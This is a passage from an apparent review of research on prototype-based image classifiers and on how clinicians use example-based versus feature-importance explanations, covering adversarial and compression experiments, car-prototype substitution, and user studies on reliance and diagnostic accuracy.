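The location of a match doesn't explain why the network counted it as one. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that a ProtoPNet is interpretable only if it treats two patches as similar exactly when a person would. They tested whether the network matches patches that look different to people, and whether it fails to match patches that look similar to them.

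Researchers added noise to bird photographs to find patches that look similar to the network but not to a person. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice. They chose the noise to weaken a prototype's match in its original place and strengthen it somewhere else. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head first matched the head in the photograph. With the noise added, it matched the bird's stomach with an even higher score, and the network still named the right species.

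Hoffmann and colleagues then tried this on 200 photographs that the network had classified correctly. They counted a success if they could move at least one of the five strongest matches to a different place. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 and 93.0% with a ResNet-34. Requiring only one match to move is a generous criterion, but such high rates leave little doubt that the weakness is general.

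Adversarial training, which includes deliberately altered images in the training data, cut the success rates to 34% and 27%. It also lowered accuracy by about 20 points, from 75.8% to 56.3% for the ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the ResNet-34, a loss few designers would accept.

Hoffmann and colleagues point out that carefully chosen noise can make the explanation absurd while the prediction stays correct, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the displayed resemblance is sound. One objection is that such noise rarely occurs by accident and can fool nearly any neural network, a weakness they acknowledge is well known.

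### A shortcut that no box can show

Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment used JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller and leaves faint marks that people barely notice. They compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species and left the rest alone, as could easily happen by accident if someone combined photographs from two sources. They then trained ProtoPNets on the mixture and tested them on photographs with and without the compression.

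| Network | Same compression as in training | No added compression |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

Half of the species had the same test photographs in both conditions, so the whole loss came from the other half. If the two halves have about the same number of photographs, the ResNet-18's accuracy on the affected species fell by roughly 70 percentage points. The network had learned to recognise those species largely by their compression marks.

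The explanations didn't reveal this. They showed heads and wings next to similar-looking heads and wings, and a viewer would have found them convincing. But when Hoffmann and colleagues removed the compression, the similarity scores dropped sharply and different prototypes ranked highest. Compression affects the whole photograph, so even a perfectly placed box couldn't have separated the compression marks from the bird.

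This shortcut is easier to prevent than the deliberate noise. When the researchers compressed half of the training images at random, regardless of species, the ResNet-18 scored 74.7% on the compressed test set and 76.3% on the original one. The similarity scores also became steadier, though they still varied somewhat. This remedy works only if the designer already suspects compression. Hospital scans might differ in other ways, such as the machine that made them. Hoffmann and colleagues worry most about medical images because people are worse at spotting an implausible match there.

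Another response is to find out what kind of resemblance a match depends on. In 2020, Nauta and colleagues proposed altering a photograph's hue, texture, shape, contrast or saturation and recording how each prototype's score changes. A designer could then tell viewers, for instance, that a match depended mainly on colour. Xu-Darme and colleagues agree that this can help but add that some matches remain unintelligible.

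### Recognising birds by comparing them with cars

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) asked whether a bird classifier needs bird prototypes. They trained ProtoViT, a part-prototype network based on a vision transformer, to classify birds. They then replaced each prototype with the closest match from a collection of car photographs and readjusted the final weights. For comparison, they did the same with photographs of 13 bird species absent from the training data.

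| Transformer | Original bird prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Car prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

In the best network, car prototypes reduced performance by only 1.5 points and did as well as prototypes from unfamiliar birds. This comparison may slightly favour the cars, because the larger car collection provided more patches to choose from.

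The loss is likely small because similarities to some 2,000 varied reference points locate an embedding quite precisely, whatever the points depict. A hiker can similarly work out a position from the distances to enough landmarks, even if none of them is nearby. The final weights then only have to map positions to species. This also fits the finding that ProteinPNet kept most of its accuracy with random patches as prototypes.

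The modified network still computes its predictions from its prototypes. In one explanation, the strongest evidence for a least auklet, a small seabird, is that its eye resembles a car's headlight. The network gives this match a score of 3.23, where 4 is the maximum. The explanation is faithful in the narrow sense that it reports numbers the network used in its calculation, but a viewer learns almost nothing from it about auklets or the network.

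The experiment supports the conclusion that high accuracy doesn't show that the prototypes are meaningful. Baniecki and Biecek go further than this when they see it as evidence that prototype networks are inherently uninterpretable. An ordinary ProtoViT takes its prototypes from photographs of the right species, and those may illustrate its embeddings much better than cars do. PIP-Net has no projection step, so this particular substitution wouldn't work on it.

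PIP-Net did badly, however, when Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Nets on skin lesions and on bone X-rays and then showed them photographs of birds. The networks treated about 65% of the birds as familiar, compared with 12.9% for the network Nauta and colleagues trained on pets, and never abstained. PIP-Net's ability to detect inputs that resemble none of its prototypes may therefore depend heavily on what it was trained to recognise. Baniecki and Biecek also showed that someone who controls a network's training can keep people who read its explanations from seeing what its predictions depend on.

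### Why a plausible match is weak evidence

A car headlight is clearly a bad reason for identifying a bird, but subtler mismatches are harder to spot. Confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes, adds to the difficulty, because a viewer who reads that two patches match will look for a way in which they do. Even when the prototypes showed cars, Baniecki and Biecek could describe some of the matches sensibly, such as black wings with black car doors and orange feathers with orange paint. They warn that such descriptions are biased guesses about what the network learned, and that people guess in the same way when the prototypes show birds.

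No viewers judged the matches in these experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that people would see no difference between a photograph and its compressed copy. That assumption is reasonable, but it leaves open how often people and networks disagree about ordinary patches.

In HIVE, a 2022 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, people often failed to identify a model's prediction from shortened ProtoTree explanations. This is some evidence that people don't always see the resemblance the model does, but participants could also have failed because the box was in the wrong place or because two prototypes were too few, and the cause can't be determined from their scores. The people who rated PiPS prototypes judged the resemblance directly, and their middling ratings suggest that many matches were not obvious.

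### Whether a prototype keeps one meaning

A viewer who has learned that a prototype stands for a wheel should be able to find the matching wheel in a new photograph. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 people.

DisParQ adds prototypes to DINOv2, a large image network trained on unlabelled photographs, without changing the network's weights. For each photograph, it selects up to 16 prototypes from a shared set of 1,024 and assigns every location to one of them. A lorry's wheel and a sports car's wheel can share a prototype because a separate code records how each differs from the typical wheel. A small network then predicts DINOv2's summary of the photograph using only the prototypes, their locations and these codes. A simple classifier using this prediction reached 83.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% for one using DINOv2's own summary.

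In the study, each participant answered 21 questions about finding parts, seven each for DisParQ, PIP-Net and CFM. CFM builds on a network trained with images and text and can label its concepts with words. Each question showed the patches that best matched a prototype, next to a new photograph with four marked regions. Participants chose the region where they thought the model had located the prototype, or "none of the above". They didn't know which method had produced each prototype.

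| Images | DisParQ | PIP-Net | CFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 65.0% | 63.6% | 50.0% |
| Cars | 72.9% | 63.6% | 56.7% |
| PartImageNet (various animals and objects) | 69.3% | 53.2% | 48.6% |
| All | 69.1% | 60.1% | 51.5% |

Guessing would have scored at most 25%, so people could learn something from all three kinds of prototype. DisParQ's lead was statistically significant overall and in every comparison except with PIP-Net on birds.

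The study tests fairly directly whether people can anticipate a model, because the correct answer was the region the model had chosen. But a participant could choose that region for a different reason, for example by recognising a wheel's shape when the model relied on the tyre's colour. Choosing among four marked regions is also easier than finding a part in an unmarked photograph. Even with the best method, participants chose the wrong region nearly a third of the time.

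In another 21 questions, participants rated from 1 to 5 how consistently a prototype's patches showed the same feature. These ratings poorly predicted how well they could find the parts. DisParQ's lead in the ratings was largest on birds, where people found its parts only slightly more often than PIP-Net's. On PartImageNet, people gave all three methods similarly low ratings, yet they found DisParQ's parts 16 points more often than PIP-Net's. A designer who only asks people whether prototypes look consistent could therefore pick the wrong method.

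Pardyl and colleagues also measured consistency without human judges. They described a labelled part, such as a dog's head, by the prototypes found in it, and searched other photographs for the region with the most similar description. On PartImageNet, the region they found was the same kind of part 79.7% of the time for DisParQ and 66.6% for PIP-Net's prototypes before the training stage that uses class labels. The figures fell to 36.8% and 29.8% on birds, where the test is harder because it distinguishes 15 points on each bird.

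The same measure shows that training for accuracy can damage a prototype's meaning. ProtoQuant normally adjusts its underlying network to the classification task before it learns prototypes. On PartImageNet, this raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 85.2% to 89.1% but reduced the share of parts whose closest match was the same kind of part from 79.2% to 30.7%. Many part-prototype networks also adjust the underlying network during training, and their designers usually judge the result mainly by accuracy, so they could miss a similar loss.

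### What "interpretable by design" guarantees

A ProtoPNet's design guarantees the arithmetic that leads from similarity scores to a class score, but guarantees nothing about how the network turns pixels into embeddings or how the software turns similarity scores into boxes. A viewer comparing two patches relies on both of those steps. Xu-Darme and colleagues therefore conclude that networks of this kind aren't inherently self-explanatory, since a decision based on distances between embeddings can still be unintelligible. Hoffmann and colleagues are more cautious and say they don't dispute the general usefulness of prototypes. The results fit this milder view better, because a displayed resemblance can mislead, sometimes badly, but the DisParQ participants still found the right region far more often than they would have by chance.

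A network's design can't show whether its similarity scores match the resemblance people see, so each trained network needs testing. A designer can hide everything outside the box around the matching region and check whether the score stays the same, save the photographs at a different compression level and check whether the same prototypes score highest, and ask people to find a prototype's match in new photographs. Results from one network are a poor guide to another. Across four related designs, changes outside the box reduced similarity by averages ranging from 3.4% to 23.7%.

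A network could pass all these tests and still rely on a bad reason. For example, if doctors tend to photograph suspicious skin lesions next to a ruler, a network might learn a ruler prototype for malignant lesions. The box would surround the ruler, people would agree that the two rulers look alike, and the prototype would consistently match rulers across photographs. The explanation would be accurate, and a doctor who read it would have good reason to reject the prediction.

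## Whether clinicians understand similar cases better than feature importance

Supporters of explanation by example expect clinicians to understand a similar past patient more easily than a chart of feature contributions. In the few studies that have compared the two, clinicians rated similar patients as easier to understand but tended to prefer feature importance. Researchers found no clear difference between the two in how much advice clinicians took or how accurate their decisions were. Three of the four studies showed retrieved similar cases and the fourth showed invented ones, so the results don't directly apply to learned prototypes.

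### Five outcomes that studies often merge

The claim that clinicians "understand" one explanation better than another can refer to very different measurements. Suppose a doctor sees the invented risk model's score of 1.3 for the 70-year-old with a lactate of 3, together with an explanation. A researcher could then measure five outcomes:

- Rated understandability is the doctor's own opinion of how easy the explanation is to follow.
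- Tested understanding is whether the doctor can work out how the model behaves, for example that a 75-year-old with a lactate of 2 would get a lower score.
- Preference is which explanation the doctor would choose to have.
- Reliance is how far the doctor's decision moves towards the model's advice.
- Diagnostic accuracy is how often the doctor's final decision is correct.

An explanation that does well on one outcome may not do well on another. A doctor might find a past patient's record easy to follow because its format is familiar, yet wrongly conclude from it that the model relies mainly on age. The same doctor might prefer a feature-importance chart because it is quicker to read. Relying more on the model makes doctors more accurate when it is right and less accurate when it is wrong.

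### What the clinicians saw

In 2022, researchers in Ireland surveyed 25 practitioners who care for pregnant women, including 19 obstetricians, about a model that predicted whether women with a body mass index above 25 would develop gestational diabetes, a form of diabetes that begins in pregnancy. The model used family history of diabetes, age, weight, white cell count and week of pregnancy at the first visit. Each practitioner judged four real cases, two with a SHAP chart and two with the most similar past patient. In each pair, the model was right about one woman and wrong about the other.

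Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, studied a model that uses intensive care admission notes to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. They showed 32 clinicians, 25 of them nurses, one example of each of four displays. Two of the displays highlighted words in the note, one using LIME and the other using attention weights. A third showed the three most similar past patients, and the fourth gave reasons for and against the prediction, written by the language model GPT-4.

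*How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues, 2023) tested four classes of explanation on 41 medical practitioners. Naiseh's doctoral thesis, *C-XAI* (2021), gives detailed results for what appears to be the same experiment. The participants, 26 doctors and 15 pharmacists, each confirmed or rejected ten prescriptions in a mock-up of a prescribing system. The system made a recommendation for each prescription, and half of the recommendations were wrong.

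For two prescriptions, participants saw no explanation. For the others, they saw one of these, twice each:

- how much each feature contributed to the recommendation
- how much each feature counts in the model overall
- a similar patient
- a counterfactual, such as the platelet count at which the system would have confirmed the prescription instead of rejecting it.

There was no real model behind the mock-up. Naiseh designed the scenarios with a cancer specialist.

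*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment. A version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned 153 primary care physicians to one of four displays. Each physician diagnosed 12 photographs of skin conditions and could enter up to three diagnoses per photograph. One display showed only the AI's prediction and confidence. Another added a Grad-CAM heat map, a third added three similar images, and the fourth added a text written by a language model. A separate group of 623 lay people used the same kinds of display to tell melanomas from harmless moles.

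| Study | Participants | Examples | Feature importance | Outcomes compared between displays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish survey | 25 practitioners, mostly obstetricians | One retrieved patient | SHAP | Preference, reliance |
| Hou and Wang | 32 clinicians, mostly nurses | Three retrieved patients | LIME, attention weights | Rated understandability, preference |
| Naiseh | 41 doctors and pharmacists | Invented similar patients | For one recommendation and for the whole model | Rated understandability, reliance, accuracy |
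| Xu and colleagues | 153 primary care physicians | Three retrieved images | Grad-CAM | Reliance, accuracy |

None of the four studies tested how well clinicians understood the model. They did not ask clinicians to predict what the model would do with another patient, which is the kind of test Hase and Bansal gave students. The four studies' results on understanding are therefore clinicians' opinions of their own understanding.

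The studies also differed in how closely their examples were tied to the models they were supposed to explain. The Irish researchers used straight-line distance between patients, which does not reflect how the model weighs the features. Hou and Wang trained a separate embedding for the search. Xu and colleagues seem to have measured distance in the classifier's own embedding, so their images probably best reflect what the model treats as similar.

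In all three studies with real retrieval, the search returned only cases with the outcome the model had predicted, so the examples match the prediction even when it is wrong. Suppose the model wrongly predicts diabetes, and four of the five most similar past patients never developed it. The practitioner sees only the fifth, who did. An unrestricted search would also have returned the other four, giving the practitioner evidence against the prediction.

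### Rated understandability

The strongest evidence for similar cases comes from Naiseh's experiment. In their published highlights, Naiseh and colleagues report that practitioners found two classes of explanation more understandable, without naming them there. The thesis identifies them as similar patients and counterfactuals. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Understandability | Reliability | Technical competence |
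|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | 2.65 | 2.89 |
| Feature importance for the whole model | 2.15 | 2.54 | 2.81 |
| Feature importance for one recommendation | 2.36 | 2.89 | 3.00 |
| Similar patient | 3.38 | 2.81 | 2.89 |
| Counterfactual | 3.65 | 2.95 | 3.46 |

For one recommendation, practitioners rated explanations using similar patients a full point higher for understandability than feature importance, which is a large difference on a five-point scale. But seeing a similar patient did not make the system seem more reliable or competent. Practitioners gave it the same competence rating with a similar patient as with no explanation.

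The understandability question mixes understanding with willingness to use the system, and the ratings don't show how much each contributed. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I will use the AI because I can understand how the system behaves." A doctor who understood the system perfectly but decided not to use it would have to disagree.

The statistical analysis also seems to have overstated the sample size. The 41 practitioners each rated each class of explanation twice, giving 82 ratings per class. The reported test has the form it would have for 82 separate people, so it apparently treated each person's two ratings as independent. The difference in understandability is large enough that it would probably remain in an analysis that accounted for the repeated ratings, but the smaller differences in the thesis are less certain.

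Interviews with 16 of the participants help explain the ratings. One said that examples resemble what clinicians do in practice, but that an example "is not a proper explanation" because it doesn't connect the patient to the AI's decision. This comment counts against the argument that examples suit clinicians because clinicians think in cases.

Practitioners misread feature importance even after an introduction to it. One saw that a blood test was the most influential feature and wondered whether to screen prescriptions using that test alone. Another asked what it meant for a patient's age to have a 35% influence. When shown similar patients, participants didn't know how the system defined similarity, and some wanted to choose which features it used to find a match.

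Hou and Wang found a much smaller advantage. Their clinicians rated similar patients as more understandable than LIME, but the two displays received similar amounts of positive and negative feedback. When participants ranked all four displays by understandability, similar patients came first, second, third and last about equally often. GPT-4's written reasons did best, and the attention-weight display did worst, partly because it highlighted words such as "of" and "with".

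The difference was in the same direction in both studies, but its size varied. Neither study showed that clinicians who found similar patients easier to understand knew more about how the system worked.

### Preference

At the end of the Irish survey, practitioners chose which explanation they would want in a real system. Twelve of the 25 (48%) wanted both SHAP and the similar patient, ten (40%) wanted SHAP alone, one (4%) wanted the similar patient alone, and two (8%) wanted neither. In total, 22 wanted SHAP and 13 wanted the similar patient.

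Although the sample is small, the ten-to-one split in favor of SHAP among those who chose a single explanation is hard to attribute to chance. If the two explanations were equally popular, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. This preference may be limited to obstetricians, however. All ten participants who chose SHAP alone were obstetricians, while all four dietitians wanted both explanations. One of the two midwives also wanted both, and the other chose the similar patient.

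One obstetrician objected that a single similar patient doesn't show the current patient's risk, and suggested comparing the patient with a large group instead. Reporting, for example, that 30 of the 100 most similar women had developed diabetes would address this objection and still be an explanation by example.

Hou and Wang's clinicians also preferred other displays. Fifteen of the 32 ranked GPT-4's written reasons first and 12 ranked LIME first. Similar patients came last for use in real clinical settings, where Hou and Wang report an average ranking of 4. Nobody ranked attention weights first, so if all 32 ranked the displays, the remaining five must have put similar patients first, and 4 can't be a literal average. It more likely means that similar patients came fourth overall.

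These results contradict Hou and Wang's conclusion that clinicians strongly preferred techniques that replicate clinical reasoning, such as similar patients and written reasons. The rankings support it only for written reasons. However, more clinicians agreed that similar patients increased trust than agreed that LIME or attention weights did. Clinicians can evidently find an explanation understandable and reassuring without wanting to use it at work.

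Their comments suggest why. Seven clinicians thought similar patients would help with clinical tasks, such as planning treatment or supporting a diagnosis. But 14 criticised the quality of the explanations, for example because the past patients had come to hospital with different complaints or the display highlighted irrelevant medications. One participant also said that highlighted words save time in clinical work, while longer explanations suit less urgent settings.

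### Reliance

The Irish researchers measured reliance by asking for two estimates of each woman's risk, one before and one after the practitioner saw the model's prediction and explanation. They then calculated the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}.$$

The model classified each woman as high or low risk, and the researchers treated a high-risk prediction as advice of 100% and a low-risk one as advice of 0%. A practitioner who raises their estimate from 40% to 70% after a high-risk prediction has a weight of advice of 30/60, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the practitioner ignored the advice, and 1 means they followed it completely.

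Practitioners took a substantial amount of advice with each explanation, and the amounts didn't differ significantly. They left their estimate unchanged in 11 of 50 judgments with SHAP and 9 of 50 with a similar patient. Those who said they preferred SHAP alone didn't take significantly more advice with it.

Neither explanation helped practitioners tell good advice from bad. They took about as much advice when the model was wrong as when it was right. With similar past patients as the explanation, they took slightly more when it was wrong, although this difference could easily be due to chance. Practitioners may have struggled partly because they saw only examples that agreed with the model, so they never saw a past patient whose case contradicted a wrong prediction.

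The survey has no condition in which practitioners saw the prediction without an explanation, so the prediction might account for the entire shift in their estimates. Counting "high risk" as 100% also distorts the measure. If a practitioner takes "high risk" to mean 60% and moves from 40% to 60%, they have fully accepted the advice, but their measured weight is only 0.33.

Naiseh's experiment included a condition without explanations. The thesis reports the percentage of cases in which practitioners agreed with the system and the percentage in which their decisions were correct. Because each condition contained 41 correct and 41 wrong recommendations, these two percentages are enough to estimate how many of each kind practitioners followed.

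| Explanation | Correct recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 24 of 41 | about 17 of 41 |
| Feature importance for one recommendation | 37 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Similar patient | 37 of 41 | 19 of 41 |

Showing practitioners similar patients had almost the same effect as showing them feature importance. With either explanation, they accepted far more of the correct recommendations and slightly more of the wrong ones, though the second increase was not statistically significant. Naiseh rightly concludes that the explanations did not help people recognise wrong recommendations, since practitioners still accepted nearly half of them. But the explanations made reliance more appropriate overall, because most of the extra agreement was with correct recommendations.

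Xu and colleagues' results for lay participants show that an explanation can increase reliance on both good and bad advice. The table gives the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the AI's output.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
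| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Accuracy still rose overall because the AI was right on about ten of every 12 images. If people reacted the same way to a weaker AI, showing them similar images would reduce their accuracy once the AI was right less than about 61% of the time. The threshold for Grad-CAM is about 62%, so the choice between the two displays matters much less than the AI's accuracy.

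The physicians lost almost no accuracy when the AI was wrong, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues describe them as resilient to wrong advice, and Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that they were "not tripped up" by it. However, they had little accuracy to lose, because their first diagnosis, made before they saw the AI's output, was correct only 11.5% of the time. If the AI misled a physician into replacing one wrong diagnosis with another, the physician's accuracy would not change.

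Medical students are a better comparison because they did the same task. They relied on the AI more than the physicians did, which supports the idea that expertise protects against bad advice. However, this comparison can't show whether similar images or heat maps protect more.

### Diagnostic accuracy

In Naiseh's experiment, practitioners made the correct decision 72.0% of the time when shown similar patients, 70.7% when shown feature importance for a single recommendation, and 59.8% with no explanation. Having an explanation seems to have helped, but the two types differed by only one correct decision out of 82.

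Xu and colleagues found large gains for physicians in all four groups. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Display | Gain in accuracy of first diagnosis, points | Gain in accuracy of top three diagnoses, points |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | 25.8 (16.8 to 34.9) | 45.0 (35.2 to 54.8) |
| Grad-CAM | 21.6 (12.7 to 30.5) | 48.8 (39.2 to 58.4) |
| Similar images | 21.0 (11.2 to 30.7) | 43.8 (33.3 to 54.3) |
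| Language-model text | 17.7 (9.0 to 26.4) | 36.9 (27.5 to 46.3) |

The differences between displays were not statistically significant. Grad-CAM and similar images were 0.6 points apart on the first diagnosis. The confidence intervals are wide enough that either could be better by roughly 13 points, so the experiment doesn't show that the two are equally good.

Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. This matches the averages for the first diagnosis, but Grad-CAM has the largest gain for the top three. The intervals are too wide for either ranking to be reliable, so a more cautious reading is that adding an explanation to the prediction did not detectably help physicians.

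The AI was right about 79% of the time, but after seeing its prediction, physicians gave the correct first diagnosis only about 33% of the time. They could have scored far higher by copying the AI. About 60% had the correct diagnosis somewhere in their top three, so many of them apparently listed the AI's suggestion second or third. Their caution protected them from some bad advice but also led them to reject much good advice, and similar images didn't solve this problem any better than heat maps did.

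### Possible reasons for the mixed results

Small samples explain some of the uncertainty. With 25 participants, the Irish survey could detect a strong preference but not a modest difference in reliance. The dermatology experiment had 153 physicians, but only about 38 per display. Xu and colleagues also divided them by whether they made their own diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's, which left about 19 for each combination of display and order.

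Naiseh's participants rated similar patients much higher than feature importance, while Hou and Wang's saw little difference. Chance can't easily explain this, and the quality of the examples is a more likely cause. Naiseh wrote the scenarios with a specialist, so the similar patients could be as relevant as their designers wanted. Hou and Wang had to retrieve real patients from hospital records and had no labelled data to teach the system which patients a clinician would consider similar. Naiseh's result may therefore show how understandable good examples can be, rather than examples found by an imperfect search like Hou and Wang's.

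Their displays also took different amounts of work to read. A participant in the mock-up could read that one patient's history resembled another's, while Hou and Wang's participants had to compare four patients' admission notes, full of abbreviations that varied between notes. Similar events could appear under different names, which made the notes harder to compare and may have worsened the search. In the LIME display, orange and blue distinguished words that counted for an outcome from words that counted against it, but in the similar-patient display they distinguished matching terms from terms that didn't match.

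Each participant in that survey judged each display from a single example, so one poor set of past patients could give someone a bad impression of the whole method. The Irish practitioners saw only two similar patients, one for each of two women, so their opinions of this type of explanation also depend heavily on the particular cases.

The feature importance explanations varied just as much. The Irish survey used a SHAP chart of five familiar features, with a short text stating which ones raised or lowered the risk, which is probably close to the easiest kind to understand. Naiseh's participants saw percentages that several of them misread, and Hou and Wang's saw shaded words scattered through a long note. The preference for SHAP over one past patient in the Irish survey doesn't conflict with the preference for an invented past patient over confusing percentages in Naiseh's study, because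 the practitioners were choosing between different explanations.

The clinicians' jobs may also matter. An obstetrician who estimates risk every day might want to know what raised the model's estimate, while a dietitian might also want to see a comparable patient. Intensive care nurses have little time to read three old admission notes. In the earlier bronchiolitis study, even the two experts disagreed about which past cases were useful, which is another reason not to treat clinicians as one group. But none of the newer studies has enough people in each role to separate the effect of the job from the effects of the task and the display.

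### The missing comparison with learned prototypes

None of these studies compared learned prototypes with feature importance. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 39 nurses and physicians, compared feature importance with counterfactuals and rules but did not include examples. The model being explained predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. A rule might be a set of conditions on heart rate and oxygen that is enough to put the patient at high risk.

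Participants saw all three explanations for each of five artificial patients based on real records. They rated whether they understood each explanation, whether it helped them understand the model and whether it increased their trust in the model. They also ranked the five features they considered most important and could change the ranking after each explanation.

Feature importance had the most significant positive effects on every measure. Nearly half of the clinicians preferred to see several types of explanation together, similar to the 48% in the Irish survey who wanted both. Counterfactuals scored highest in Naiseh's experiment but did less well here. This difference also suggests that results depend as much on the task and the display as on the type of explanation.

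The design may have favoured feature importance. In the feature-importance display, Brown and colleagues showed the five features with the largest contributions, plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule, so it often contained more information than the other displays. Participants also had to list important features in the ranking task, which is almost exactly what a feature-importance explanation provides. A doctor could learn a lot from the example of a typical deteriorating patient without changing that list. Prototypes would therefore be at a disadvantage if they were added to the same survey.

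Brown and colleagues list four earlier studies with clinicians that compared types of explanation, including Hou and Wang's. They don't describe any of the four as using learned prototypes. Researchers have tested prototype models with clinicians in other ways. For example, the trial in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* used a prototype model to estimate gestational age but had no feature-importance condition.

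The results for similar cases don't show how well learned prototypes would work for clinicians, and prototypes could do better or worse. A prototype represents many cases, so it might address the obstetrician's objection to relying on one patient, especially if the display also showed how many past patients it represented and what happened to them. Prototypes also stay the same from one patient to the next, so doctors could get to know them over time. But the nearest prototype will usually be less similar to the patient than the nearest stored case, and clinicians already complained about poor matches.

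A fair comparison would need to use the same model for both groups. If one group used a prototype network and the other used an ordinary network with Grad-CAM, any difference in their diagnoses might come from the networks' accuracy. Researchers could avoid this by computing Grad-CAM or SHAP for the prototype network, so that both groups see the same predictions. They could then test understanding by showing clinicians an altered patient case and asking what the network would predict, instead of asking them to rate their own understanding.

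## How clinicians perform with prototype models

Some clinicians have become much more accurate with the help of a prototype model, but there is little evidence that the prototypes caused the improvement. A clinician can follow a model's prediction without looking at the explanation. Two small trials, one on estimating fetal age and one on judging lung nodules, compared predictions alone with predictions plus learned prototypes. In a third trial, on recordings of brain activity, clinicians always saw predictions and prototypes together. None of the three trials compared prototypes with SHAP, LIME or Grad-CAM.

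### Adapting ProtoPNet to estimate gestational age

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trial. Ten UK clinicians, nine sonographers and one doctor training in obstetrics, estimated gestational age (how far a pregnancy has progressed) from ultrasound images of the fetal head. Sonographers normally measure the head and look up the result on a growth chart. In the trial they had to judge age by appearance alone, which they are not trained to do.

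ProtoPNet sorts images into classes and age is continuous, so the researchers divided the range from 13 to 42 weeks into 13 classes, most about two weeks wide. The model might predict "18 to 20 weeks", for example. The researchers gave it five prototypes per class, or 65 in total.

They also removed ProtoPNet's separation loss and let every prototype count towards every class. A patch that is typical of 20 weeks may also be good evidence for 22 weeks, but the separation loss would push it away from images of the older fetus.

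As a result, each class score depended on all 65 prototypes, too many to show a clinician. The researchers set every weight below 0.25 to zero and retrained the last layer, which left 34 prototypes. According to the paper's supplement, the four prototypes that contributed most then made up 78.5% of the predicted class's score on average, up from 43.1%. Clinicians saw these four, chosen for their contribution to the predicted age range, so the display might not show why a neighbouring range scored lower. The shortened score sheets for penguins had the same weakness.

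### Three stages with the same 65 images

Each clinician assessed the same 65 images in three stages, at least 24 hours apart. They saw only the image in stage 1. Stage 2 added the model's prediction, and stage 3 added the four prototypes with heat maps.

| Average over ten clinicians | Image only | With prediction | With prediction and prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
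| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence in own estimate, 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm", 1 to 5 | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |

Seeing the model's prediction reduced the clinicians' error by about a third, a statistically significant improvement. Adding prototypes reduced it by a further 1.4 days, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). That test treats the stages as if different people had completed them. Comparing each clinician with themselves is more sensitive, but the 95% confidence interval for the average change across the ten clinicians still runs from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse.

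Even the 1.4-day difference may not be due to the prototypes. Every clinician completed the stages in the same order, so by stage 3 they were seeing each image for the third time and had more practice with the model. A control group that repeated stage 2 instead of moving to stage 3 would have shown how much clinicians improve without explanations.

The model's error on these images was 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates. They had reason to be cautious, since both the task and the model were unfamiliar, but the prototypes did not lead them to use the model's advice significantly more.

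Clinicians' confidence rose at each step, although the second rise was only 0.06 points. That rise was statistically significant, but the test seems to have counted ratings of individual images as independent, because ten people can't produce p-values as low as the ones reported. Trust did not change significantly, and the averages moved toward less trust. Agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" went from 2.50 to 3.10 when clinicians saw the prototypes. By the end of the trial, they were also less comfortable with using machine learning for this task in their own practice.

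### Weight of advice and appropriate reliance

Nicolson and colleagues used two measures of reliance. One was weight of advice, also used in the Irish diabetes survey, which is how far a clinician moves from their first estimate toward the model's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. It works better here because the model's advice is an age rather than a label such as "high risk". They excluded images where the clinician's first estimate was already within a week of the model's.

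Suppose a clinician first estimates 190 days, the model predicts 214, and the clinician changes the estimate to 208. The weight of advice is 18/24, or 0.75. The clinician relied heavily on the model, but the weight of advice doesn't measure whether they were right to do so.

The other measure, appropriate reliance, compares two facts about each estimate:

- The clinician relied on the model if the new estimate is closer to the model's than the old one was.
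- The model deserved reliance if its error was smaller than the clinician's initial error.

Reliance is appropriate if the clinician moved towards a model that was better, or didn't move towards one that was no better. It is over-reliance if the clinician moved towards a model that was no better, and under-reliance if the clinician didn't move towards one that was better. A change in the clinician's estimate from 190 to 208 days can therefore fall into different categories, depending on the true age.

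| True age in days | Clinician's initial error | Model's error | Clinician's final error | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 20 | 4 | 2 | Appropriate reliance |
| 201 | 11 | 13 | 7 | Over-reliance |
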